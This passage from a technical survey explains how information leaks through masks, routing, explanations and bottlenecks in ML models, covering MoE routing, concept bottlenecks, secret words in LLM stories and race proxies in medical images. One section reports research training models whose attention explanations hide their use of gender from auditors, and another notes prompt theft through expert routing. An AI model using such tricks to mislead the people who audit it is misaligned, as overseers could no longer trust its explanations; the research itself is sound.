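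Their explanation is that the coordinates are exact and stable from the first step, while the encoder's features keep changing as it learns, so the decoder can reduce its error sooner by using the coordinates. The more it relies on them, the less training pushes the encoder to learn about shape. The reconstructions can therefore keep improving while the encoder remains poor.

Gradient size alone is weak evidence of reliance, because it also depends on the scale of the inputs. Yan and colleagues therefore added increasing amounts of noise to one input at a time and summed the resulting increases in reconstruction error. Their reliance score is

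A(position) / [A(position) + A(features)]

where A is the total increase from adding noise to that input. A score of 1 would mean that only noise in the position labels matters. Point-MAE scored 0.87.

They then weakened the position labels in two ways. The first replaces each coordinate with its rank among the 64 centres. Heights of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.90 become 1, 2 and 3, which keeps their order but removes the distances between them. A further penalty during training makes it harder to rebuild the shape from the ranks alone. The second method gives each decoder layer a gate that can admit or block the label. The accuracy figures are again for the hardest version of the scanned-object benchmark.

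| Position labels | Reliance score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 0.87 | 88.58% |
| Coordinates with gates | 0.81 | 89.31% |
| Ranks | 0.56 | 89.41% |
| Ranks with gates | 0.54 | 90.35% |

The gates raised accuracy almost as much as the ranks did but barely changed the score, so something besides reliance on position must also affect accuracy. The score also should not fall to zero, because the decoder has to know which patch it is rebuilding.

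The final accuracy is the same as that of PCP-MAE, which Yan and colleagues say still depends on position in the same way. But these figures come from fine-tuning the whole network, which can make up for what the encoder failed to learn earlier. They also froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier on its features, which better measures what the encoder had learned from the hidden patches. Accuracy was then 76.5% for Point-MAE, 81.0% for PCP-MAE and 82.5% for their own model.

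### Routing that depends on later tokens

In a language model, the hidden answer is the next token, which the causal mask is supposed to hide. Some mixture-of-experts models can leak it even when the mask is correct and the code has no error like the one in Zamba2, because their routing depends on the whole text.

In ordinary token-choice routing, each token goes to the few experts with the highest scores for it. Some experts may then receive far too many tokens while others sit idle. In expert-choice routing, each expert instead takes a fixed number of tokens, the ones that score highest for it. This balances the load perfectly, but whether an expert takes a token now depends on the other tokens' scores.

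Suppose an expert processes the two highest-scoring of four tokens, and the first three score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If the fourth scores 0.2, the expert processes the first and second tokens, but if it scores 0.8, the expert processes the fourth instead of the second. The second token's hidden state then depends on a token that comes after it. When tokens from several users are routed in the same batch, attackers can exploit this to steal prompts.

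Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information the pattern of selections can carry. Let there be T tokens and N experts, and let each token go to K experts on average. Each expert then takes m = KT/N tokens. It can choose them in C(T, m) ways, the number of different sets of m tokens out of T. With N experts, the capacity per token is

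I = (N / T) · log₂ C(T, m)

A simple bound makes this easier to evaluate. C(T, m) is a product of m factors, each larger than T − m, divided by m!, which is at most mᵐ. It is therefore larger than ((T − m)/m)ᵐ. Writing R = K/N for the share of tokens that each expert takes, this gives

I > K · log₂((1 − R) / R)

In the paper's example, each token goes to 2 of 16 experts on average, so R is 0.125 and (1 − R)/R is 7. The bound is 2 · log₂ 7 ≈ 5.6 bits per token in each layer, or about 50.5 bits over nine layers. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits, so the expert selections have more than enough capacity to reveal the next token.

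However, a routing scheme can have the capacity to carry information about future tokens without leaking any. In token-choice routing, a token that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible pairs, which amounts to 6.9 bits per layer and 62 bits over nine layers. These bits reveal nothing about future tokens, because the choice depends only on the token's own hidden state. The formula shows that expert-choice routing could leak the next token, but only an experiment can show whether a trained model uses that leak.

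Wang and colleagues ran that experiment on a model with two billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. They varied the size of the chunk within which tokens compete for selection. A chunk of 8,192 tokens spans four training sequences, so any one later token has little influence on whether an earlier one is selected. A chunk of 512 tokens covers only a quarter of a sequence, so nearby later tokens have more influence. The smaller chunks produced an abnormal drop in loss of about 10%.

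The researchers then kept the small chunks but shuffled the tokens across the batch before the experts selected among them. Each token now competed mostly with tokens from unrelated passages, and the abnormal drop disappeared. A general benefit of small chunks would have remained after the shuffling, so the model must have been using information about later tokens in the same passage.

The 10% measures the leak only relative to the models with larger chunks, which also used expert-choice routing and could have leaked a little themselves. But the shuffled run had no remaining advantage over those models and no sign of a large disadvantage, which suggests that the larger-chunk models gained little from later tokens.

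This leak is harder to notice than the ones in image models, where a classification test eventually reveals poor features. Language-model developers often judge a model by its loss on new text. If they compute that loss on complete passages with the same routing, the leak improves the test result too, because the passages include later tokens that would not exist yet when the model writes.

### Balancing experts without looking ahead

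Wang and colleagues propose keeping token-choice routing and adding a bias to each expert's score when tokens choose experts. After each training batch, the program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. It uses only the load from earlier batches, because adjusting the biases to the current text would let later tokens affect earlier ones again.

In a model with one billion parameters, the busiest expert received 4% more tokens than average, compared with 72% more under the usual method of adding a penalty for imbalance to the training loss. Perplexity improved slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50. Balancing over many batches avoids the competition between tokens that exact balance within every batch would still require.

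Expert-choice routing has another attraction, which is that it can spend more computation on some tokens than on others. Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity*, obtained this without looking ahead by adding null experts, which do no computation and output zero. Each token still chooses for itself, but some of its choices can be null. For N real experts and a target share ρ of real choices, the router needs

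M = N(1 − ρ)/ρ

null slots. With 64 real experts and a target of one half, that is 64 null slots, and a token that makes eight choices uses four real experts on average. A penalty during training encourages the router to use all slots equally often. The penalty looks at many tokens together, but it only adjusts the weights and does not enter into the choice for any particular token.

Kilian and colleagues tested the design on models that process images and text. At the same average amount of computation, a model with null experts scored 71.9 on counting tasks and 87.2 on reading text in images, compared with 69.8 and 85.9 for a model without them. In a smaller model, the share of expert computation spent on image tokens fell from 74% to as little as 36%, although the router had no labels identifying those tokens. Training loss kept falling as the researchers added null experts, but benchmark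 scores peaked when about half the choices were null. Access to later tokens during routing cannot explain this divergence, because the router uses only each token's own hidden state.

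## Masks and bottlenecks that carry more than intended

In point-cloud autoencoders, the positions of the hidden patches revealed the hidden shape. A mask on an ordinary photograph can also leak information if the mask's shape depends on what the photograph shows. For example, if a censor blacks out every face in a picture, viewers can still count the faces.

### Class labels in the shape of a mask

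In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found this leak in a standard test of attribution methods. These methods score each pixel of an image by its importance to a classifier's decision. To compare them, researchers remove the highest-scoring pixels from every image, fill the gaps with a fixed value and train a new classifier on the result. They take a larger drop in accuracy as a sign that the method is better at finding important pixels. The test assumes that removing the pixels keeps their information from the new classifier.

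Suppose the classifier has to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution method marks the object, so removing the marked area leaves a gap on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The new classifier can tell the class from the gap's position, so its accuracy doesn't fall at all and the method gets the worst possible score.

Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after filling. Then

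I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term on the right is the feature information, what the remaining pixels reveal about the class to someone who already knows the mask. The second is the mask information, what the mask's shape alone reveals about the class. The third is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the filled image.

Suppose that in the example both sides are equally likely and the background is plain. The feature information is zero, because only background remains, and the mask information is one bit. If the gap is visible, the filled image shows the mask, so the third term is zero and the filled image reveals the whole bit. If the filling matched the background perfectly, the image would look the same in both classes, so the third term would be one bit and cancel the mask information.

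To measure the mask information in real photographs, Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on the masks alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a classifier that saw the full images. When the filling was a fixed value, another network could tell filled pixels from original ones almost perfectly, so the third term could cancel very little.

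To fix this, the researchers filled each gap with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the gaps much harder to find. This also changed the test results. With fixed filling, one of four related attribution methods came last when the researchers removed the most important pixels first, but came first when they started with the least important. With the blended filling, it came first both times. Across eight methods, the correlation between the rankings from the two removal orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61. These changes suggest that the retrained classifiers had been using the gaps, which the 80% figure alone does not show.

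### Explanations that encode the answer

A model can also learn to pass information through its choice of what to mask. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied explanation methods made of two networks. A selector picks a few features of each input and masks the rest, and a predictor classifies the input from what is left. Users take the selected features as the explanation. But when the two networks train together, the selector can work out the class on its own and signal it to the predictor through its choice of features.

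Jethani and colleagues experiment on images of handwritten digits with 28 by 28 pixels. The location of one visible pixel can therefore carry log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits. They prove that the optimal selector picks at most one feature if the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalizes larger selections.

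One method, L2X, classified 96.0% of digits correctly from a single visible pixel. Jethani and colleagues then trained a separate evaluator on random pixels, so that it could not learn any code in the selector's choice of pixels. It classified only 11.4% of digits correctly from L2X's selections, close to guessing. The exact figure means little, because random selections left about half the pixels visible and the evaluator had almost never seen a lone pixel. Still, a single pixel's brightness could not identify a digit 96% of the time, so L2X's choice of pixel must have carried information about the digit.

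Their remedy also trains the predictor on random selections. The predictor scored 93.8% on the digits, and the independent evaluator scored 86.7% on the remedy's selections. On chest X-rays, where the task was to recognize an enlarged heart, the evaluator scored only 52% to 54% on the selections of three jointly trained methods. Two radiologists ranked all four methods and gave the new one an average rank of 1.08.

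A selection can even reveal a feature that it leaves out. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain, for whom doctors measure troponin, a sign of heart injury. If the level is abnormal, a heart scan best predicts survival, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector that shows the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others therefore reveals the troponin result. In simulated data with this structure, the jointly trained methods selected the feature corresponding to troponin only 24% to 62% of the time, while the new method always selected it.

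Redacted documents carry the same risk. If a clinic blacks out a paragraph only in the records of patients with HIV, anyone who sees the black bar can infer the diagnosis. To prevent this, the clinic would have to black out the same part of every record or hide that anything is missing.

### Mixing before masking

A mask can also come too late. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to tell whether a Wikipedia biography was about a man or a woman. They had labelled the biographies by their pronouns, so a model that read the pronouns could be right every time. During training they added a penalty for attention to gendered words:

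−λ log(1 − a)

Here, a is the total attention on those words, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The experiment tested whether a model could appear to ignore gendered words while still using them.

The simplest model applied attention directly to a separate vector for each word. Another ran a recurrent network over the text in both directions before applying attention, so each word's vector also contained information from the surrounding words. With the strongest penalty, attention to gendered words fell below 1% in both models, but both still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly.

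The researchers then set the attention to gendered words to exactly zero in the trained models. The recurrent model was still right more than 99% of the time, because its vectors for the other words already contained the information. The simple model's accuracy fell to about 50%.

Comparing this accuracy with that of models trained on biographies with anonymized pronouns helps separate the leak from proxy inference. A recurrent model trained this way reached 63.3%, so the remaining words cannot account for the 99% accuracy. The simple model reached 66.8% when trained this way, compared with 50% after the change to its attention. The version trained with pronouns had learned to depend on them and made little use of other clues. Its drop to 50% therefore shows that the mask worked, but not that the rest of the biography contains no clues to the person's gender.

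Before the researchers set the simple model's attention to gendered words to zero, training had produced another way around the penalty by making the vectors for those words much longer. A weight of 0.01 on a vector 100 times the usual length contributes as much to the sum as a weight of 1 on an ordinary vector. Attention therefore has to be exactly zero to act as a barrier.

BERT can use information from words that receive almost no attention. Pruthi and colleagues blocked attention between gendered words and other words in every layer, but let one summary position attend to both. That position's attention to the gendered words fell below 0.001%, yet the model still classified 99.9% of biographies correctly.

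A mask therefore has to act before the first step that mixes positions and in every later layer, as the span veto does. A mask applied only at the end blocks the positions where the secret was written but not the positions it has since spread to.

An auditor who looks only at attention weights can miss information that a model uses. In another task, the models had to tell surgeons from other physicians in biographies where gender was a useful clue. Pruthi and colleagues showed three people the words with the most attention and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's, although both models used gender and were about equally accurate.

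### How a concept score carries other facts

Other designs try to restrict information by limiting what one part of a model passes to the next. A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, has two parts. The first turns an input, such as a photograph of a bird, into scores for concepts that people have chosen, such as stripes or a hooked beak. The second predicts the species from those scores alone. Users can then see which concepts led to a prediction and correct any that are wrong. The scores are supposed to carry no information about the photograph beyond those concepts.

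The scores are usually probabilities, which can carry more information than the answer to a yes-or-no question. For example, the first part might give striped birds a "probability of stripes" of 0.70 if they are over water and 0.73 if they are over land. A user would read both numbers as "probably striped", but the second part can check whether the number is above 0.715 and recover the background without error.

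Training does little to prevent such a code. The usual loss for a striped bird is the negative logarithm of the score. A score that alternates between 0.70 and 0.73 gives an average loss of 0.3357, compared with 0.3355 for a constant score of 0.715. If knowing the background lowers the loss for predicting the species by more than this difference of about 0.0002, training the two parts jointly favours the code.

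*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective, which requires each unit to predict its concept but does not prevent it from carrying other information. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures the leak as I(Y; Ĉ | C), where Y is the label, Ĉ the probabilities and C the yes-or-no concepts. This has the same form as the earlier measure of what an output reveals beyond the permitted information.

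Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated the leak with two concepts that should have been useless. A model had to tell odd from even handwritten digits using only the predicted probabilities that each digit "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so neither concept was ever true. The model should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

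The researchers trained the first network before they introduced the odd-or-even task, so its training did not reward encoding that distinction. It leaked this information because a concept's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so the two probabilities preserved part of the layout of the data. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the main direction in which the images varied, and that position alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

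Joint training makes the leak larger. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues made the label positive if at least two of three independent facts were true, but gave the bottleneck units for only two of them. They measured performance by the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With only yes-or-no answers for two facts, the best possible score is 0.875, which a network given the true answers reached. The jointly trained bottleneck scored 0.999, so it must have carried the third fact in its outputs for the other two.

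### Remedies and their cost

Mahinpei and colleagues also gave the network a spare unit for missing concepts, but it did not reliably capture them, and the labelled units still leaked information. Making the concept representations uncorrelated did not stop the leakage either, because uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other.

Rounding every probability to yes or no removes the code in the stripes example, but it also removes legitimate uncertainty. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, measured the effect of this loss on small artificial datasets and a version of the digit test. They also tried a compromise that runs the concept network many times with random parts switched off, rounds each result and averages the rounded results. The table gives accuracy on questions with two answers.

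| Data | Probabilities | Yes or no | Averaged votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept unrelated to the label | 85.6% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Digits that match neither concept | 67.3% | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| Concept impossible to determine in one class | 99.7% | 51.9% | 95.2% |
| Concept slightly ambiguous in one class | 99.5% | 48.6% | 59.5% |

In the first two rows, anything above 50% is a leak, and both remedies removed it. In the last two, a model may legitimately use its uncertainty about the concept. Averaging the votes recovered most of the lost accuracy in one case and little in the other. Lockhart and colleagues conclude that the averaged votes contain no leaked information, but an average is still a number between 0 and 1, so it could still carry some. Their experiments show only that it carried nothing useful on these datasets.

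Even yes-or-no answers can leak withheld information if there are enough of them, because twenty can distinguish about a million cases. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random boundaries through the data, captured more about the digits than one might expect.

Almudévar and colleagues instead penalize whatever a unit carries beyond its concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is the squared distance between the unit and a fixed target, +3 for yes and −3 for no. They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the stripes example, the log-odds of 0.70 and 0.73 differ by only 0.15, so with that much noise a reader could correctly guess water or land about 53% of the time. The model could widen the gap between the two values, but that would increase the penalty.

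### The case for leaving the leak open

Sealing the bottleneck can greatly reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, and Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real lists are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model with no concept for scales needs some other information to recognize reptiles. On a bird dataset with only 22 concepts, a sealed model identified 47.6% of species correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.3%, and its concept scores were almost as accurate as the sealed model's (93.65 against 93.90, where 100 is perfect).

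Espinosa Zarlenga also disputes that the leak makes such a model harder to interpret, because critics seldom define interpretability in a measurable way. Of the five largest weights for each species in the leaky model's final layer, an average of 4.31 were also among the sealed model's five largest. Two sealed models with different random starting weights shared 4.45. The leaky model's predictions also improved when users corrected its concepts. Both results depended on a loss term that trains the model to predict well when all its concepts are correct. Without that term, the overlap fell to 2.01.

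The overlap shows that the leaky model uses the named concepts much as the sealed model does. It is little evidence of how the model uses the 500 other units, whose many small weights could together matter a great deal. The extra 26 points of accuracy must come from information outside the 22 concepts, which a user cannot identify from the concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the leaky model's explanations are partial but considers them better than a sealed model's, which are equally partial and explain worse predictions.

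That is a reasonable position if the bottleneck is meant to explain decisions. But if a bank uses one to keep an applicant's sex out of a credit decision, a leak that improves accuracy may be what the bank wanted to prevent. Espinosa Zarlenga treats such fairness and privacy concerns as legitimate but sets them aside as problems of neural networks in general.

Correcting concepts in a leaky model is also less reliable than it first seemed. Espinosa Zarlenga had called leakage benign if the extra units hold all the missing information and each concept's own information stays in its own unit, while noting that the label predictor matters too. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Espinosa Zarlenga, proves that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when the second condition holds exactly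 and the first holds arbitrarily closely. The predictor may have learned to work with the concept network's typical errors, and correcting one number without changing the extra units disrupts this.

They tested this on the bird dataset by correcting 50 concepts one at a time in random orders. In models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term, 91.2% of these sequences at some point left average predictions worse than with no corrections. The harm was usually small. An additional penalty for harmful steps lowered the share to 51.4% and reduced accuracy only from 78.21% to 78.11%.

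### Secrets that show in a model's stories

The weakest barrier is an instruction, because the secret stays in the prompt, where the model can attend to it at every step. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave language models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked them to write a short story on any subject. A reader, by default the same model without the secret, received two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that belonged to a given word, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The request for a story was the same for every word, so proxy inference from the permitted text was impossible.

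The reader often matched a story to its secret word, even though no story contained the word. When the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The table shows how often the reader was right, by model and task. In the second column, the prompt told the writer to avoid every theme or image connected with the word.

| Model | Stories | Stories, told to avoid the theme | Essays | Short jokes |
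|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 71.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 53.3% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 51.2% | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 45.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 49.5% | 50.0% |

Each figure for stories comes from about 420 trials, but these reuse the same stories across 105 pairs of words, so they are weaker evidence than 420 independent trials. Two other sets of words gave similar results, 60% to 78% for the first four models. GPT-5.4 was below 50% on all three sets, which suggests that its stories carry a signal that the reader misinterprets. But DeepSeek scored exactly 50% when it read GPT-5.4's stories.

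The stronger instruction made most models write conspicuously far from the secret. Told to hide "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives at more than ninety. The reader then tended to choose the wrong story, so somebody who knew this could reverse its choice and be right about 75% of the time for Opus. The signal was harder to use without that knowledge. When Holtzman and West warned the reader to look for avoided themes, it scored clearly above chance on stories from only two models, Opus (59.5%) and Grok 4 (69.8%). The stronger instruction also made the word harder to guess. Readers allowed up to 20 guesses named it in 45 of 210 attempts under the ordinary instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one.

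Distraction helped some models hide the secret. Prompting Llama 4 to focus on a decoy word lowered the reader's accuracy on the real secret from 79% to 51%, while the decoy became detectable 71% of the time. Sonnet's stories showed no such shift. Moving the secret from the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, to the user's message made it easier to detect in all five models, with accuracy reaching 93.6% for DeepSeek.

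Two small Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion reached 84%. Part of this difference may come from the reader, since a small model reading its own stories may miss clues that a larger one would detect. For example, Opus matched DeepSeek's stories correctly 86.7% of the time, while DeepSeek itself did so 77.6% of the time.

Leakage depended on the task as much as on the model. Four of the five models leaked nothing detectable in five-paragraph essays, and none of the five did in short jokes. Jokes with a long build-up did leak, at around 70% for Sonnet and DeepSeek, so the short jokes prevented detectable leaks by leaving the models little to choose. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. For the other four, it told a joke about a library, which it also told when it had no secret. A reader given only two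 jokes cannot tell whether the choice between them reflects the secret, just as Jethani and colleagues' evaluator could not read a digit from the position of one pixel. Collecting many jokes for each secret might reveal a pattern that this test would miss.

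## Leaving a feature out of the input

Holtzman and West gave their models a secret and relied on an instruction to contain it. A designer can avoid the risk of a leak by leaving the information out of the input. The model can then learn about it only by proxy inference from the remaining input.

### Proxies for protected attributes

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) argue in *Fairness Through Awareness* that hiding sex or race from a decision-maker does not prevent discrimination, because other data, which they call redundant encodings, can reveal the hidden attribute. The common assumption that hiding it is enough is known as fairness through unawareness, or in their paper "fairness through blindness". Deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a Facebook profile, for example, almost certainly does not hide that a man is gay. An informal earlier study had found that the sexual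 preferences of a man's male friends predicted whether he was interested in men. In redlining, an older case, lenders refused to serve certain neighbourhoods, usually because the residents were poor or people of colour, and did not need to ask any applicant's race.

A redundant encoding can be spread across many fields, and it can exist without anyone knowing. Dwork and colleagues write that in months or years of online activity, information about membership in a group may be spread over the whole history. A designer cannot easily find thousands of weak clues, even if they could delete a single permitted bit that agrees with the secret 90% of the time.

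### Race in medical images

Medical scans also contain such clues, although radiologists widely believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans alone. They measured the AUC, the chance that a model rates a random patient from a racial group as more likely to belong to it than a random patient from outside the group. Guessing gives 0.5. On three collections of chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 for new patients from the collection used for training and 0.91 to 0.98 for patients from the other two. It was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

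*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a chest X-ray model with three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience, on 480 images. A simple classifier using the model's features identified race, sex and age better than the radiologists did. The radiologists had never practised the task, so the comparison leaves open whether people could learn it.

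Gichoya and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations by giving models only the suspected clue.

| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.95–0.96 |
| Complete chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 |

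The networks also did well on patients with no disease and when trained on images from only one hospital or one type of machine. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75. Balancing the data may have left far fewer images to learn from, but disease could also matter more than the other tests suggest.

Networks could still detect race in damaged images. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels and was still better than chance at 4 by 4. It was 0.74 to 0.80 on noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones. Networks could even detect race in images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) divided each image into nine squares. With any one square missing, the AUC for distinguishing White patients from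 others was still 0.90 or 0.91. With only one square left, it was 0.87 or 0.88 for squares in the top row but 0.60 to 0.75 for those in the bottom row, so some parts of the image contain much more information about race than others.

Weak clues can add up to a strong prediction. Suppose that each clue alone gives an AUC of 0.61, and that the clues are independent and follow normal distributions with equal spread. With n such clues the AUC is

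Φ(√n · Φ⁻¹(0.61)) ≈ Φ(0.28 √n)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. About 45 clues are then enough for an AUC of 0.97. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features might explain part of their result, although the combination they tested did not come close.

Later research suggests that the way hospitals take images helps models predict race. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, summarize work in which a model predicted race from only the number of pixels at each grey level. They also cite evidence that technical settings, such as whether the X-rays pass through the patient from front to back or back to front, contribute a great deal to these predictions. *RadDiff* (2026), which uses AI to describe how two sets of images differ, likewise attributes race prediction largely to causes outside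 the patient's biology. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart but predicted race less accurately. The race predictions did not carry over well between hospitals and seemed to rely on characteristics correlated with race.

These findings are consistent with the single-hospital test, because staff in one hospital using one machine may still position patients differently. But nobody has identified a set of clues that explains all of the accuracy, so a designer does not know what to delete.

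### Whether diagnostic models use race

The networks trained to predict race show that the images contain racial information, but not what a disease-detection network does with it. Banerjee and colleagues froze a disease-detection network and trained a new final layer to predict race from its features. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. They thought such networks would probably use racial cues in their decisions.

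In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) reply that this test cannot show that a network uses race. Suppose a network computes two features, x₁ and x₂, and the disease depends on x₁ + x₂ while race depends on x₁ − x₂. The network needs both features to detect the disease. A new final layer can then read race from them perfectly, even though race plays no part in the diagnosis.

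Glocker and colleagues also examined their model's errors. On X-rays from a Boston hospital, it wrongly reported "no finding" for 25% of Black patients and 19% of White patients who had a finding. When the researchers resampled the test images so that the groups matched in age and in how common disease was, the figures were 21% and 20%, so the composition of the test set explained most of the difference. But the model still detected fluid around the lungs in only 80% of cases in Black patients, compared with 85% in White patients, a gap that the composition of the test set did not explain.

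Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, concluded that diagnostic models use demographic shortcuts. They trained thousands of models and found that those whose features revealed more about a patient's group also had larger differences in error rates between groups. When the group was race and the diagnosis was fluid around the lungs, the correlation was 0.71. But this correlation doesn't show that information about race causes the differences in error rates, since some training settings might increase both.

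Removing information from a model's features gives more direct evidence. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) took features from six existing image models. Four of the models had learned from everyday images, one from biomedical images and one from chest X-rays. The researchers trained simple classifiers on these features to diagnose ten findings. They then subtracted everything in the features that a linear formula could predict from race, and retrained the classifiers. Race could be predicted from the original features with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing it lowered the diagnostic AUC by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.77, but removing it lowered the diagnostic AUC by 0.018, twelve times as much.

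A nonlinear probe could still recover race from the edited features with an AUC of 0.91, a known limit of linear erasure. So Kim and colleagues repeated the test with a nonlinear removal method for five attributes, and sex and race again mattered least. They tested linear classifiers on top of frozen models, so a network trained end to end for diagnosis could behave differently. For the classifiers they tested, the evidence suggests that race is easy to recover from the features but contributes very little to the predictions.

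Error rates can still differ between groups. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers in each of two hospitals. No classifier ranked sick patients above healthy ones significantly better in one racial group than in another. But hospitals usually apply one cut-off score to everyone, and at that cut-off, false-alarm rates differed significantly between racial groups for 107 classifiers in the first hospital and 54 in the second. In the first hospital, the median difference was 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding, and in the second it was 6. The same pattern appeared with an image encoder with random weights, so it doesn't depend on anything the encoder learned in training.

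Kim and colleagues reported an average gap of 0.069 in diagnostic AUC between racial groups. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that the best and worst of several groups always differ somewhat by chance, which may explain part of that gap. Either way, hiding race from the classifier does not make its errors equal across groups.

### Names and identities in text

Ordinary writing is full of proxies too. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) concluded that language models can infer personal attributes from what people write, without having memorized anything about the writer, on a scale that was previously unattainable. They also concluded that neither anonymizing the text nor training models to behave well was an effective defence. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a study of one AI system's security and privacy, lists age, location and occupation among the attributes that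 Staab and colleagues inferred from indirect clues.

Suppose a woman writes that the ferry was full on the way to her night shift and that her daughter starts secondary school in September. An anonymization tool that removes names, addresses and dates of birth would delete almost nothing, and a reader could still guess at her city, occupation and age. Suppose also that the city has a million people and the clues reveal her sex, which of 15 age bands she is in and which of 200 occupations she has. If these groups are equal in size and independent, 1,000,000 / (2 × 15 × 200) ≈ 167 people fit the description, and one more detail might identify her.

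Financial researchers have measured the same problem with companies instead of people. They test forecasting methods on old news because they know what happened next. A language model may also have this information, which makes its forecasts look better than they would have been at the time. To avoid this error, called look-ahead bias, many researchers hide which company the news is about.

Leaving a feature out of the input takes more than deleting a name. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes a program that removes abbreviations and approximate matches of a company's official name from headlines. For a headline about Apple, it also removes other terms related to Apple. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) masks names, ticker symbols and target prices in analysts' reports, along with any statement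 that a target has risen or fallen, but keeps other forecasts and the analysts' reasoning.

What remains is often enough. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) gave models masked news and asked them to choose the right company from four. Guessing by how much news each company usually attracts would be right 28% of the time. Commercial models were right in 62% to 74% of cases. If a model either recognizes the company or guesses at the baseline rate, the share r that it recognizes satisfies

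r + 0.28 (1 − r) = accuracy

which gives 47% to 64%. A drug approval or the number of a chain's stores can be as distinctive as a name.

The choice of wrong answers affects the baseline. With three companies drawn at random, a guess based on news activity alone would be right 36% of the time, because the true company always has news and the others may have none. To prevent this, the researchers chose wrong answers with similar news activity. They also note that recognizing a company is different from remembering how its shares performed, so the 62% to 74% measures how often the mask fails to hide the name, not how much the forecasts improve.

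### Pretending not to know the future

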